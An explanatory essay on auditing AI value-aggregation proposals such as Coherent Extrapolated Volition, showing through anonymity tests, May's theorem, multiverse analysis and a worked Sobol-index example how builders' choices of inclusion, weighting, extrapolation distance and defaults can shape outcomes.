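# Sensitivity analysis as an audit of value aggregation: how far outcomes depend on the builders' parameter choices

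## How a value-aggregation design works and which settings its builders choose

Value aggregation means combining the values or preferences of many people into one ranking, choice or objective. Elections do this with ballots, and markets do it with money. Some proposals would have a very powerful AI work out what people in general want, or what they would want after more thought, and act on that rather than on its programmers' opinions. Before such a system can compute anything, its builders must supply numbers and rules that determine whose values it includes, how it compares one person's wishes with another's, how much further thought it assumes people have done, and what it does when they still disagree.

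Sensitivity analysis means recomputing a result under different inputs to see how much it changes. Applied to value aggregation, it would let outsiders estimate how much of the system's answer comes from the participants' values and how much from its builders' choices.

Builders can't hand those choices to the system too, as Seth Baum (2020) explains in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*. Society has many possible aggregate views, not one, and the result depends on who counts, how the designers find out what those people value, and how they combine the answers. A collective process can revise its own rules later, but how it revises them depends on how somebody first set it up. For example, women in the United States first got the vote when men voted to give it to them. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, similarly conclude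 that aggregating over people moves the moral choices in a design, often to places where they are hard to see.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

The main worked-out proposal of this kind is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004). It starts with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is there. The diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would respect his decision but leave him without a diamond, so Yudkowsky says Fred's *volition* is for box B. A person's extrapolated volition is what they would want if they knew more, thought more and understood themselves better. Fred's is easy to guess, but CEV needs a machine that models minds well enough to make far harder guesses for everyone alive, including how people would change if they grew up further together.

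"Coherent" means that the machine acts on its guesses only where people's extrapolated wishes strongly agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement on a reference site for AI alignment, illustrates this with two cases. Nearly all humans, on reflection, might object to a machine that turns them into paperclips, but they might never agree on pizza toppings, however much they reflected. The AI should then prevent people from being turned into paperclips but not intervene in their choice of toppings.

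CEV remains a proposal, and Arbital calls it far too hard a target for anyone's first advanced AI. *Position* (2026) objects that CEV requires solving the whole extrapolation problem, and *Positive Alignment* (2026) declines to assume that human flourishing extrapolates to a coherent endpoint. CEV is still the most useful case for an audit because its author wrote down so many of the choices.

Yudkowsky wanted a design that would not make its programmers rulers. They are "ordinary shmucks", he writes, who have earned no larger vote than anybody else. But he concedes that the starting conditions have a large effect on the human species whatever the programmers intend. Once the system revises its own rules, different starting definitions of "volition" might all lead to the same endpoint or to different ones, each satisfactory by its own standard. He is fairly relaxed about this because he thinks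 life is chaotic, and that a bird chirping at the programmers' window might also change the far future.

A builder may have a very good idea whom a voting rule will favour, and can act on it. Choosing a voting rule therefore differs from relying on a bird's chirp, since nobody can tell in advance whom a chirp will favour.

### The four levers

Some notation will keep the choices apart. Let i stand for a person and x for an option that the AI could pursue. Write u_i(x) for how highly person i now values x, and u_i(x, d) for how highly that person would value it after extrapolation over a distance d, so that d = 0 gives back present values. A lever is a parameter that the builders must fix, and there are four here:

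- inclusion, the set N of people whose values enter the calculation;
- weighting, the numbers w_i that fix how much each included person's values count, together with the scale for measuring strength of preference;
- extrapolation distance, d, which is how far the idealized values are from those a person holds now, and how hard they would be to explain to that person;
- the default, x0, which is what happens when values conflict, data are missing or no option wins clearly, and which includes the starting point for any bargaining.

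A setting is a value for one lever, or a combination of values for all of them. The outcome is F(N, w, d, x0). In the simplest version, the system adds up w_i × u_i(x, d) over everyone in N, picks the option with the largest total, and falls back on x0 if no option wins by a clear margin. CEV does not commit to a weighted sum, and Yudkowsky calls his quantities ad hoc, but any procedure that returns a definite answer has to set all four inputs in some way.

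**Inclusion.** Yudkowsky starts from the billions of humans now alive and lets their extrapolated majority decide whether to admit chimpanzees in a later round. Arbital keeps that base and defends it against several alternatives, including counting other mammals directly. Counting them might build in a moral mistake, and if humans would come to care about animals on reflection, their extrapolated values will protect animals anyway. Extrapolated animals might also want things that their human advocates would regret. It may also be fairer to people who don't care about animals if those who do spend some of their own share of influence on protecting them.

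Arbital acknowledges that the worries about moral error and strange wishes would justify too much exclusion, since a project team could use both to exclude everyone but itself. The argument therefore has to rest on fairness, which here is a rather political matter: animals don't sponsor the project and can't withdraw their support or get angry about being excluded. The dead are excluded on similar grounds. They won't complain, "people who are still alive" is a simple line around everyone in the current political process, and a supermajority of the living can choose to include the dead afterwards. Young children and uncontacted tribes can't complain to the builders either, but they are included because they will live in the resulting future and because ignoring powerless living people seems a worse way to behave.

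Those judgments are defensible, but other people would defend different ones. A reader's comment under the Arbital page lists five candidate weightings: equal weight for every living person, equal weight for every creature whose wishes a system could plausibly extrapolate, weight by present influence, equal weight for all humans who have ever lived, and weight for people who would have existed in future generations. Baum notes that about a quarter of living humans are under 15, so a voting age like those in ordinary elections would exclude many people, and that future generations could vastly outnumber everyone alive.

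**Weighting.** One person, one vote looks like a complete answer, but CEV also counts how strongly people feel. In Yudkowsky's example, a strong, unmuddled preference of 10% of humanity might counter a minor, muddled preference of 60%. ("Muddled" means self-contradictory: you would complain if you got the banana and complain if you didn't.)

Suppose 60 people in 100 prefer option A with strength 1, 10 prefer option B with strength s, and the rest don't mind. With equal weights, B wins when 10s exceeds 60, so the minority must care more than six times as much as the majority. If the builders halve the strength of muddled preferences, and only the majority's are muddled, the majority's total drops to 30 and the minority need only care more than three times as much. If the builders instead rescale preferences so that each person who cares about this question counts as 1, A wins by 60 to 10 however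 large s is. The people and their opinions are the same in all three calculations, and so is w_i if it means only a headcount. The definition of weighting therefore has to include the scale.

Baum raises a harder case, in which some people hold values that they refuse to trade against anything, and two such people may disagree. A system that took these values literally would assign infinite strength to opposing values and could not calculate a result. Capping the strength lets the calculation finish but misrepresents what those people believe.

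A more obvious temptation is to weight people by merit. Yudkowsky considers weighting them by wisdom and kindness and strongly dislikes the idea. He says that if the programmers also defined "wisdom", they would be taking over the world by proxy. The reader who commented on Arbital objects to equal weights instead. Because equal weights cut the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator, the reader considers them a poor way to secure those people's cooperation if the aim is to avoid conflict.

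Yudkowsky grades extrapolation distance by how a person's present self would react to the idealized wish. At a short distance, the person would readily agree with the wish once someone explained it. At a medium distance, they would need extended education and argument, after which the wish would seem obvious in retrospect. At a long distance, they would find it incomprehensible.

The requests of extrapolated people also count for less as their distance from us grows, and positive requests lose weight faster than prohibitions. Suppose our unimaginably remote future selves would probably place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't follow. Yudkowsky writes that this may be no reason to fill present lives with cheesecake, but it is probably a reason to stop people destroying the cheesecakes that exist. To implement this, an engineer would need at least two rates of decay in addition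 to d itself, and the essay gives neither rate.

Builders could choose a respectable-sounding value of d because they expect it to produce the result they want. Yudkowsky imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are cautious enough to adopt something like CEV. Because only about a quarter of the world is Muslim, they would favour extrapolating everyone to a medium distance, which they expect, perhaps wrongly, to be far enough for all of humanity to embrace Islam. More reflection is also not obviously a neutral improvement. Baum's counterexample is the philosopher David Benatar, whose careful reasoning led him to conclude that having children is wrong, and hence that humanity should die out.

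None of this is a specification. Later in the same essay, Yudkowsky demotes the rules about coherence and influence, which govern how much agreement an action needs and how distance discounts it. He says he had been confusing a starting procedure with a pleasant world to live in, and that these rules belong mainly to the pleasant world. In a starting procedure, they might require so much agreement that humanity could never replace the programmers' first attempt. He would restore them only if they didn't cause this inertia. So an auditor can't hold a CEV project to the 10-against-60 passage or to the cheesecake rule, but the builders still have to set these parameters before the first run.

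Under the 2004 design, the AI may not guess when the extrapolation is too chaotic to read. By default, it either leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, suspends itself, or carries out a controlled shutdown. Calling a programmer is cautious, but it sends the hardest cases back to the builders.

Arbital proposes something more elaborate, in response to a specific fear. Suppose 90% of humanity, even after ideal reflection, would happily legalize the ownership of artificial sentient beings as slaves. The people who built the system might then regret having built it. The suggested safeguard runs like this:

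1. The system extrapolates everyone on Earth and works out a joint result.
2. It separately extrapolates the people who contributed to the project, weighted by their contribution. This group votes the joint result up or down and cannot amend it.
3. If the vote is yes, the system carries out the joint result. If it is no, the system computes a fallback. It starts again from all living humans, but discards those parts of their extrapolated decision-making that would disregard everyone else if they had unchecked power.
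4. The contributors vote on the fallback. A yes puts it into effect, and a no shuts the AI down safely so that people can think again.

The contributors vote only as simulated, idealized versions of themselves, which spares the real ones the temptation of looking at the output. But "weighted by contribution" is itself unsettled. Arbital suggests some mix of what a person did, what one could rationally have expected it to accomplish, and how much they did out of what they could have done. A billionaire who gave 1% of a fortune does well on the first measure and badly on the last. And the arrangement sits awkwardly with the principle that builders get no larger vote. Everyone else has one share in the joint result, while contributors have that share plus two vetoes. (Defaults for bargaining raise separate trouble, such as a starting point that gives each person a chance of becoming dictator.)

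### Builder advantage and the audit question

Yudkowsky saw that builders could abuse their freedom to try again. He called it "gerrymandering", after the drawing of electoral districts to help one party, to flip through acceptable designs for one that suited you especially well. He would allow about three tries, which he equates to 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of 3). Sixteen tries, which he thinks far too many, would come to 4 bits. The contributors' vote has three possible endings (joint result, fallback, shutdown), so it too carries at most 1.6 bits. If each of the four levers has only three defensible settings, there are 81 combinations, or 6.3 bits, and a builder who can forecast the results can choose among them without running any. Bits count the alternatives but don't measure how different they are, so the choice gives the builders no power if all 81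 combinations lead to the same outcome.

Seth Baum (2024) warns in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* that designers could look through the ethically defensible options and choose the one most likely to produce the outcome they prefer. They could give a respectable argument for every setting, and a rule that treats all names alike would not stop them.

What an auditor needs to measure is builder advantage: how much better the outcome serves the builders' own values than those of everyone else. To put it on a scale, let v_i(x) be person i's values rescaled so that their worst available option scores 0 and their best scores 1. Then

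builder advantage = average of v_i(F) over the builders − average of v_i(F) over everybody else

where "everybody else" includes people whom the builders left out of N. If the outcome scores 0.8 on average for the builders and 0.5 for the rest, the advantage is 0.3. The yardstick involves choices of its own. Using present values keeps it from shifting whenever d does, but it would mark Fred down for receiving box B, so an auditor who takes extrapolation seriously should also compute it with values extrapolated to some fixed distance.

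A positive figure proves little by itself, because builders whose tastes happen to suit a popular compromise will come out ahead under almost any rule. The audit has to check how much F changes across the reasonable range, meaning the settings that informed people without a stake in the result could defend, and whether the builders' chosen setting gives them a markedly larger advantage than the others in that range.

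## What anonymity tests detect and what passes through them

Swapping people in the data is a simpler check than recomputing the result under other settings. If two people trade places and the outcome changes, the system must be treating them differently. A system is anonymous if no such swap changes the outcome. Testing for anonymity protects against builders who give their own names extra votes, but not against builders who get the outcome they want by choosing the other settings.

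To define anonymity exactly, give each person i a record r_i, which holds everything the system stores about them. F is anonymous if, for every possible list of n records and every permutation π (a reassignment of the n records to the n people),

F(r_π(1), r_π(2), …, r_π(n)) = F(r_1, r_2, …, r_n).

The builders' settings stay the same on both sides of the equation.

### Running the test

An auditor who can run the software turns the definition into a procedure:

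1. Run the system on a set of records and save the outcome.
2. Shuffle the records among the people and change nothing else.
3. Run the system again and compare the outcomes.
4. Repeat with other shuffles and other sets of records.

One mismatch proves that the system is not anonymous, but matches are weaker evidence that it is, because nobody can try every shuffle. Hornischer and Terzopoulou (2024) note in *Learning How to Vote with Principles* that 55 voters can be arranged in about 10^73 ways. They trained neural networks to pick election winners, then tested each network on 400 sets of ballots with 50 shuffles per set. Two of their designs read the ballots in a fixed order, so a voter's position could matter. Depending on the version, these networks kept the same winners through all 50 shuffles for only 77.8% to 92.2% of the sets, even though their training had rewarded anonymity. A third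 design, which first averages the voters' rankings, kept the same winners for 100% of the sets.

The choice of ballots can matter more than the number of shuffles. Suppose a majority vote among 55 people secretly counts person 1 twice. The extra vote changes the result only when the margin is one vote and person 1 is on the losing side. If everyone votes by tossing a coin, the margin is one vote in about 21% of elections. This drops to 7% if each person has a 60% chance of preferring A, and to about 0.2% at 70%. An auditor who tests only on landslides will probably miss the double vote, so it helps to construct near-ties.

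With access to the source code, an auditor may be able to prove anonymity for all inputs. Mehta and Hsu (2025) developed a method in *A Hoare Logic for Symmetry Properties* for proving how a program's output changes when its input changes in a specified way, such as a reordering of votes. The proof works through the program command by command and combines the results. Using a prototype tool, they also found that a published model of a dynamical system lacked a symmetry its authors had claimed.

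If a system uses random numbers, a permutation test has to compare the probability of each outcome before and after the shuffle. The 2012 local elections in New South Wales, Australia, transferred some votes by random sampling, so the same ballots could elect different people on different runs. Conway, Blom and colleagues (2016), in *An analysis of New South Wales electronic vote counting*, reran the count for each contest a million times to estimate every candidate's chance of winning. Comparing single runs that use the same random numbers wouldn't be enough, because after a shuffle those numbers would select different ballots.

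### May's theorem

Suppose three voters choose between A and B, and a deterministic rule always picks one of the two. The voters can produce 2^3 = 8 patterns of votes. A rule assigns a winner to each pattern, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible rules. An anonymous rule can use only the number of votes for A, which is 0, 1, 2 or 3, so only 2^4 = 16 of these rules are anonymous.

Some of the 16 are perverse. Under one of them, A wins with exactly one vote and loses with two. Requiring the rule to be monotone, so that an extra vote for A never makes A lose, cuts the number to five. Each of these gives A the win if A has at least t votes:

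| Threshold t | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 | A always wins |
| 1 | A needs one supporter |
| 2 | The majority wins |
| 3 | A needs everyone |
| 4 | B always wins |

*Reliability of decisions based on tests* (2020) defines monotone more strictly, excluding the constant rules at the top and bottom, which would leave three rules. The threshold is a default, since it determines what happens when support for A falls short. With 100 voters there are 102 thresholds, all anonymous.

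A neutrality test swaps the options instead of the people. Every vote for A becomes a vote for B and vice versa, and the winner should switch too. Suppose A needs all three votes but gets two, so B wins. After the swap, A has one vote and B still wins, so the rule fails. Of the five thresholds, only t = 2 passes.

Kenneth May proved the general result, which also allows for indifferent voters and tied outcomes, in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision* (1952). He showed that with two options, simple majority is the only rule that always gives a definite answer (A, B or a tie) and is anonymous, neutral and positively responsive. Positive responsiveness means that if A is tied or ahead and one person moves towards A, then A wins.

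Hansen (2009) sets out the short proof in *Kenneth O. May*. Anonymity means that only the number of votes for each option matters. If A and B have equal numbers of votes, swapping their labels doesn't change the counts, so a neutral rule must return a tie. Positive responsiveness means that one more vote for A breaks the tie in A's favour, and further votes keep A ahead. Neutrality gives the same result for B. Hansen also shows that giving person 1 a double vote violates only anonymity, and that requiring a two-thirds majority for A violates only neutrality.

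Many reasonable systems fail a neutrality test, so failing one doesn't prove that a threshold is biased. If two voters disagree about two options and the system must pick one option, it has to favour either a voter or an option. *Most Equitable Voting Rules* (2022) studies this conflict for larger numbers of voters and options. Other systems fail by design. CEV requires strong agreement before the AI acts and much less for it to hold back, so it treats acting and not acting differently. An auditor can't count that difference as favouritism and has to ask whether the particular threshold suits the builders.

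With more than two options, even passing both tests settles little. Hansen quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow's observation that many rules then satisfy all of May's conditions. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with 23 voters:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
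| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second. C wins with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs compares the options two at a time. Majorities prefer A to B (12 to 11), B to C (13 to 10) and C to A (15 to 8). These majorities form a cycle, so the rule drops the narrowest, A over B, and B wins. All three rules pass tests that shuffle the voters or relabel the options, so a builder who had seen the ballots could choose any of the three winners by choosing the rule, and those tests would not detect it.

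### Two ways to exchange people

May's theorem represents each voter only by a preference, so preferences are the only thing to swap. *Formalizing May's Theorem* (Li, 2022) makes this explicit in a computer-checked proof, where a swap gives each of two voters the other's preference and changes nothing else. Real records also contain traits, such as age, country or contribution to the project, and the auditor has to decide whether to swap these too.

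Person i's record is r_i = (t_i, v_i), where t_i is their traits and v_i is their values. A whole-record swap exchanges both t and v between two people, while a values-only swap exchanges only v.

*Equitable Voting Rules* (Bartholdi, Hann-Caruthers and colleagues, 2018) has an example that shows the difference. Nine voters live in three counties of three. Each county elects a representative by majority, and the representatives choose a policy by majority. Voters 1 to 5 support policy A and voters 6 to 9 support policy B, so A carries the first two counties and wins. If voters 5 and 9 exchange votes but stay in their counties, the second county switches to B and B wins, although A still has five of the nine votes. If they also exchange counties, each county keeps its original votes and A still wins.

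Weights can depend on traits in the same way. Suppose contributors to the project count double. Two contributors prefer A and three other people prefer B, so A wins by 4 to 3. Swapping whole records doesn't change the result, because there are still two double-weighted people who prefer A. In general, the system adds up w(t_i) × v_i(x), and shuffling whole records only changes the order of the terms. But if a contributor and a non-contributor swap only their values, B wins by 4 to 3, and the auditor can detect the weighting.

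Neither swap detects a weight that the system computes from the values themselves. Suppose the system asks everyone twice and doubles the weight of people who give the same answer both times, on the grounds that their views are settled. If the two supporters of A are consistent and the three supporters of B waver, A again wins by 4 to 3. Exchanging two people's values also exchanges their consistency, and therefore their weights. Each person's term in the sum, w(v_i) × v_i(x), depends only on their values, so the swap leaves the total unchanged.

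The test's result therefore depends on which parts of the record count as values. The values-only swap will reveal the weight if the software stores a "settledness score" in a separate column and the auditor leaves that column in place, but not if the software recalculates the score on each run.

The auditor also has to choose when to make the swap. Conitzer and colleagues propose a system that predicts people's ratings from their personal features and then combines the predictions. Swapping features would also swap the predicted ratings, so a values-only swap must come between prediction and combination. Extrapolation raises a similar problem. Yudkowsky's Fred asks for box A only because he is wrong about where the diamond is. If the auditor gave his request to someone who knows where it is, the extrapolated wish would legitimately change. The auditor should instead swap the extrapolated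 values u_i(x, d).

A test that uses only some of the possible shuffles can also pass a rule that isn't anonymous. For example, the county system passes any shuffle that keeps the members of each county together. Bartholdi and colleagues studied rules that satisfy a weaker condition than anonymity: for any two voters, some shuffle puts one in the other's place and never changes a result. Such rules give everyone the same role, but they can give small groups a lot of power. In one, voters are arranged in a square grid, and a unanimous row together with a unanimous column decides the vote. With 10,000 voters, the 199 people in one row and one column are enough. Bartholdi and colleagues proved that every rule of this kind requires at least √n of the n voters to decide a vote, which here would be 100.

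### Settings that carry nobody's index

Some levers never refer to individuals at all. Let θ stand for all the settings without a person's index, such as a common extrapolation distance, a default or a threshold. Suppose the system applies the same formula g to each record and combines the answers with a formula h that ignores their order:

F_θ(r_1, …, r_n) = h_θ(g_θ(r_1), …, g_θ(r_n)).

Shuffling the records only reorders the n entries inside the outer brackets, and h_θ ignores order, so the outcome stays the same. The system therefore passes every whole-record swap at every setting of θ. If g uses only the values, the same argument with v_i in place of r_i covers values-only swaps. The test compares runs at one setting, so it cannot detect the power that builders get from choosing among settings.

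The proof doesn't cover a default that contains a hidden name, such as "if there is a tie, do what person 1 wants". A test on tied votes could catch that default, but each of the four levers has settings that pass anonymity tests and still favour the builders.

A rule about whom to include, such as a minimum age, can change the outcome and still pass an anonymity test. Suppose that in a population of 75 adults and 25 children, the 10 builders and 30 other adults prefer A, while 35 adults and all the children prefer B. A wins by 40 to 35 if only adults count, but B wins by 60 to 40 if everyone does. Shuffling the adults' records doesn't expose the age limit, because the children have no records among them. To detect it, the auditor would have to collect the children's values and swap them with those of adults.

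The 23 ballots above show how weighting can change the winner. If a first place is worth 1 point and a second place s points, with s between 0 and 1, A scores 8 + 4s, B scores 9 + 6s and C scores 6 + 13s. B wins if s is below 3/7, and C wins if it is above. Builders who prefer C can set s to 1/2, which gives the Borda count, a respected method more than two centuries old.

A choice of extrapolation distance passes an anonymity test as long as the same distance applies to everyone, as does the medium distance that Yudkowsky's imaginary al-Qaeda programmers choose. Suppose 40 people in 100 now prefer the builders' option, and each further step of reflection would persuade three more. The option would lose a majority vote after three steps, with 49 supporters, but win after four, with 52.

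Builders who prefer the status quo can make it the default by requiring a two-thirds majority for change, so a change that 60 people in 100 want fails. A default for unreadable data is less conspicuous. Blom, Conway and colleagues (2020) tested one on real ballots in *Random errors are not necessarily politically neutral*. Australian Senate voters can number parties above a line on the ballot paper or individual candidates below it. A vote above the line needs only a clear first preference, while one below the line needs six clear preferences. The researchers added simulated misreadings to the published ballots, with the same chance of error for every digit.

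A rule about spoiled ballots could decide a close election even though it mentions no voter or candidate. In Tasmania in 2016, the Greens candidate Nick McKim won the last seat by 141 votes over Kate McCulloch of One Nation. When researchers simulated a 1% error rate, McCulloch won consistently. More than 30% of the ballots favouring McKim were below the line, compared with fewer than 20% of those favouring McCulloch, so errors invalidated more of McKim's. The bias mostly disappeared when the researchers required only one clear preference below the line, as they did above it. This was the only one of 16 contests in which an error rate of up to 1% changed who won, and the researchers' estimates of the real rate ranged from 0.01% to 0.38%.

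Conway and colleagues found a larger effect from a mistake in the Griffith council election in New South Wales. The official software treated 182 of one elected candidate's votes as available for transfer, but by their reading of the rules the number should have been 99. They calculated that this cut another candidate's chance of winning from about 91% to about 10%. Shuffling the voters would not have exposed the mistake, because the faulty step used totals and the order of the count, not voters' identities. The researchers found it by writing their own version of the software and comparing results.

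Companies that train language models on human feedback make similar choices. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that most of the methods they survey use only the share of annotators who prefer one response to another, so shuffling the annotators can't change the result. They also explain that an idealized form of the standard way of learning from these comparisons ranks responses by a version of the Borda count. A response's score is the chance that a random annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative, so the score depends on a setting for how often each alternative is drawn.

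The 23 ballots again show the effect, with a response compared with itself counted as a tie. If the developers draw A, B and C equally often, C scores 52.9% and B 51.4%. If they draw C half the time and A and B a quarter of the time each, B leads C by 52.7% to 52.2%. Developers could cause this shift accidentally by including a second, slightly reworded copy of C.

### Favouring a trait and favouring a person

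Builders can object that favouring a trait is not the same as favouring a person. Laws set age limits and committees give their chairs extra powers, and few people call this corrupt. Bartholdi and colleagues distinguish roles from the people who fill them. For example, a university can decide what a committee chair may do long before anyone knows who the chair will be. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that AI developers might have reason to give more weight to experienced evaluators, or less to people who merely follow others. They leave open whether the democratic norm of anonymity should apply to AI training at all.

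This is a good defence of rules that people write before they know who will benefit, but the builders of a value-aggregation system choose its settings when the population already exists. They know their own traits and can survey everyone else's. Enough traits together can identify a person. For example, 33 yes-or-no questions, each of which splits the remaining people in half, could single out anyone among 8 billion. Builders don't need that much precision. If they know that their own views are unusually settled, a bonus for settled views will help them, and they can defend it without mentioning themselves.

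The objection still has some force. If half of humanity has settled views, half of humanity gets the bonus, and the builders gain little over everyone else. They may also sincerely believe in a rule that happens to suit them. But the swaps can't distinguish these cases from self-serving choices. Minimum ages of 18 and 43 pass and fail exactly the same swaps. To find out whether 43 is a suspicious choice, someone has to check the builders' ages and run the system again with a different limit.

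## How the audit is run, with a worked example

Running the system again with a different age limit is the smallest audit. A full audit varies every parameter in combination with all the others and measures how often the outcome stays the same. Most experience with this comes from data analysis, where researchers must decide which records to drop, how to measure things and which statistical model to fit. A multiverse analysis reruns a study under every defensible combination of those decisions. *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025) describes 3,072 reruns of an earlier study. Only six reproduced all four original results, and in about a third of the reruns at least one result pointed the opposite way.

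For a value-aggregation system, the audit has four steps:

1. The builders publish the setting they intend to use. The auditors write down the reasonable range, with a reason for each setting in it. Nobody has seen any results yet.
2. The auditors choose an output measure, such as which option wins, by what margin, or builder advantage.
3. They run the system under every combination of settings in the range, or under a sample if there are too many.
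4. They report the share of combinations that keep the published outcome, where the published setting ranks on builder advantage, and how much of the variation comes from each lever.

Data analysts disagree about whether the range of settings has to be chosen before the analysis is run. According to *Approximation and Progressive Display of Multiverse Analyses* (2023), the original advice was to identify all reasonable options beforehand, but a later study recommended removing combinations that turn out to produce poor models. Analysts can do this because they can check how well a model fits the data. Nobody has data on what humanity's combined values are, so an auditor who removed settings afterwards would have little basis for doing so except whether the outcome looked right.

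Failed runs are a partial exception, but the auditors should still decide in advance how to treat them. In about a third of the software engineering reruns, at least one model could not be fitted. If an extrapolation is unreadable, the builders' default determines what happens next, so the auditors should record that outcome instead of discarding the run.

*Many analyses*, by tpmorris, gives three conditions for deciding what belongs in the range. The alternatives must address the same question, they must be able to give different answers, and there must be some doubt about which answer to believe if they differ. Counting the same votes in a different order fails the second condition. A minimum age of 43 probably fails the third, since few people without a stake in the result would defend it.

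Committing to a setting first also limits a danger that the audit creates, which is that a builder could use its table of outcomes under 81 settings to gerrymander. Arbital discusses a similar problem with CEV, where builders who look at the output can catch disasters but may also be tempted to override results they dislike. It suggests letting one person look at the output and answer only "proceed" or "stop". It also warns against taking a dozen tries at defining CEV, because the version that finally passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden. Builders who respond to a bad audit by publishing a new setting should therefore have to disclose how many settings they have tried.

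### An example with two options and four levers

Suppose a system must choose between option X, which suits the builders, and option Y. A person's net preference for X is how much more they value X than Y, so a negative number means they prefer Y.

| Group | Share of people | Net preference for X | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builders | 10% | +1 | +0.10 |
| Large group | 50% | −0.6 | −0.30 |
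| Everyone else | 40% | +0.1 | +0.04 |

The sum is −0.16. X wins only if the sum exceeds +0.05, so Y wins comfortably. Each lever has one alternative setting, and somebody could offer a respectable reason for each:

| Lever | Alternative setting | Possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting | The builders count double | Their views are settled |
| Inclusion | Half the large group is left out | They are below a minimum age |
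| Extrapolation distance | The large group moves from −0.6 to −0.3 | Further reflection would soften its opposition |
| Default | X wins if the sum exceeds −0.05 | X is the status quo |

The auditors run all 2^4 = 16 combinations. Each cell below gives the winner, followed by the sum:

| | Original weight and default | Builders count double | X is the default | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
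| Original inclusion and distance | Y (−0.16) | Y (−0.06) | Y (−0.16) | Y (−0.06) |
| Half the large group left out | Y (−0.01) | X (+0.09) | X (−0.01) | X (+0.09) |
| Further extrapolation | Y (−0.01) | X (+0.09) | X (−0.01) | X (+0.09) |
| Both changes | X (+0.065) | X (+0.165) | X (+0.065) | X (+0.165) |

X wins in 10 of the 16 combinations. No single change makes it win, but five of the six possible pairs do, as does every combination of three or more. The exception is the pair that doubles the builders' weight and makes X the default, which leaves the sum at −0.06, just short of the new threshold.

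The sums use shares of the original population, even when the system leaves people out or counts the builders twice. Dividing each sum by the total weight counted would change the figures slightly but would not change any of the 16 winners.

If X wins, the builders score 1 and the other 90% of people average 0.44, because four-ninths of them prefer X. The builder advantage is therefore +0.56 if X wins and −0.56 if Y wins. These figures include the people whom some settings leave out, and they stay the same under further extrapolation because the large group still prefers Y.

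Suppose the builders publish a setting with a minimum age and X as the default. X wins, and the auditors report that 10 of the 16 combinations give the same outcome. The published setting ties with nine others for first place on builder advantage, so the builders' choice doesn't look unusual. If X had won in only one of the 16 combinations, the choice would look much more suspicious. Experts on electoral districts similarly compare a disputed map with thousands of alternatives.

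Ten out of 16 also doesn't mean that X has a 62.5% chance of being right, because the settings may not be equally likely to be correct and several may share the same mistake. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman pass on a warning about this "illusion of probability" in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*. On a stricter reading, any outcome that appears even once is possible, provided that every setting in the range is justified. The example then shows that reasonable people could have built this system to choose either option.

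### Changing one lever at a time

Many sensitivity analyses never reach that conclusion because they change one input at a time, resetting each before changing the next. In the example, this means running the original setting and four variations. Y wins all five runs, so an auditor who stopped there would report that the result was robust.

Starting the audit from a different setting can reverse its result. If the builders publish the setting with all four changes, X wins, and it still wins when the auditor reverses any one of them. By this method, X is then just as robust as Y was before.

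In *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017) explain the problem geometrically. The possible values of three inputs form a cube, with the usual values at its centre. Changing one input at a time reaches the middle of each face but never a corner. All the points tested lie within a sphere that just touches the faces and fills about half the cube. With four inputs, the equivalent sphere fills about 31% of the space, and with ten, only 0.25%. These figures overstate the coverage, because the method explores only a few lines through the sphere.

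The same researchers reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 fields. About a third used one-at-a-time sensitivity analysis, although fewer than a tenth studied models that were clearly linear. In a linear model, changing an input has the same effect whatever the values of the other inputs, so testing inputs one at a time is good enough.

The researchers suggest several reasons for the habit. Changing many inputs together is more likely to crash a model, and changing one at a time makes it obvious what caused the difference. Modellers also tend to trust their usual values and don't like to stray far from them. A less innocent reason is that a thorough analysis may show an inconveniently wide range of results. Builders who want to present their outcome as the will of humanity would have the same reason to prefer the weaker test.

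### First-order and total indices

A global analysis varies all the levers together and then works out how much each contributes. The standard measures are Sobol indices, which divide up the variance of the output. Let Z be 1 if X wins and 0 if Y wins, and give all 16 combinations equal weight. For lever j, the two indices are

first-order index: S_j = Var(E[Z | lever j]) / Var(Z)

total index: T_j = E[Var(Z | all levers except j)] / Var(Z)

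where E is an average and Var is a variance. To find the first-order index, the auditor averages the results for each setting of lever j and measures how far apart those averages are. To find the total index, the auditor holds every other lever fixed, measures how much the result varies when lever j changes, and averages this over all positions of the other levers. The total index therefore includes effects that appear only in combination.

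In the example, X wins in 62.5% of the combinations, so Var(Z) = 0.625 × 0.375 = 0.234. X wins in 4 of the 8 combinations with the original weights and in 6 of the 8 with double weight for the builders. These win rates, 0.5 and 0.75, each differ from the overall rate by 0.125, so their variance is 0.125². The first-order index for weighting is therefore 0.125² / 0.234 = 0.07.

For the total index, the auditor compares pairs of runs that differ only in weighting. If both runs have the same winner, the variance within the pair is 0. If the winners differ, it is 0.25. They differ in 2 of the 8 pairs, which gives (2/8) × 0.25 / 0.234 = 0.27. The same calculations for every lever give:

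| Lever | X wins at original setting | X wins at alternative setting | Pairs with different winners | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| Inclusion | 3 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Extrapolation distance | 3 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Default | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 0.07 | 0.27 |

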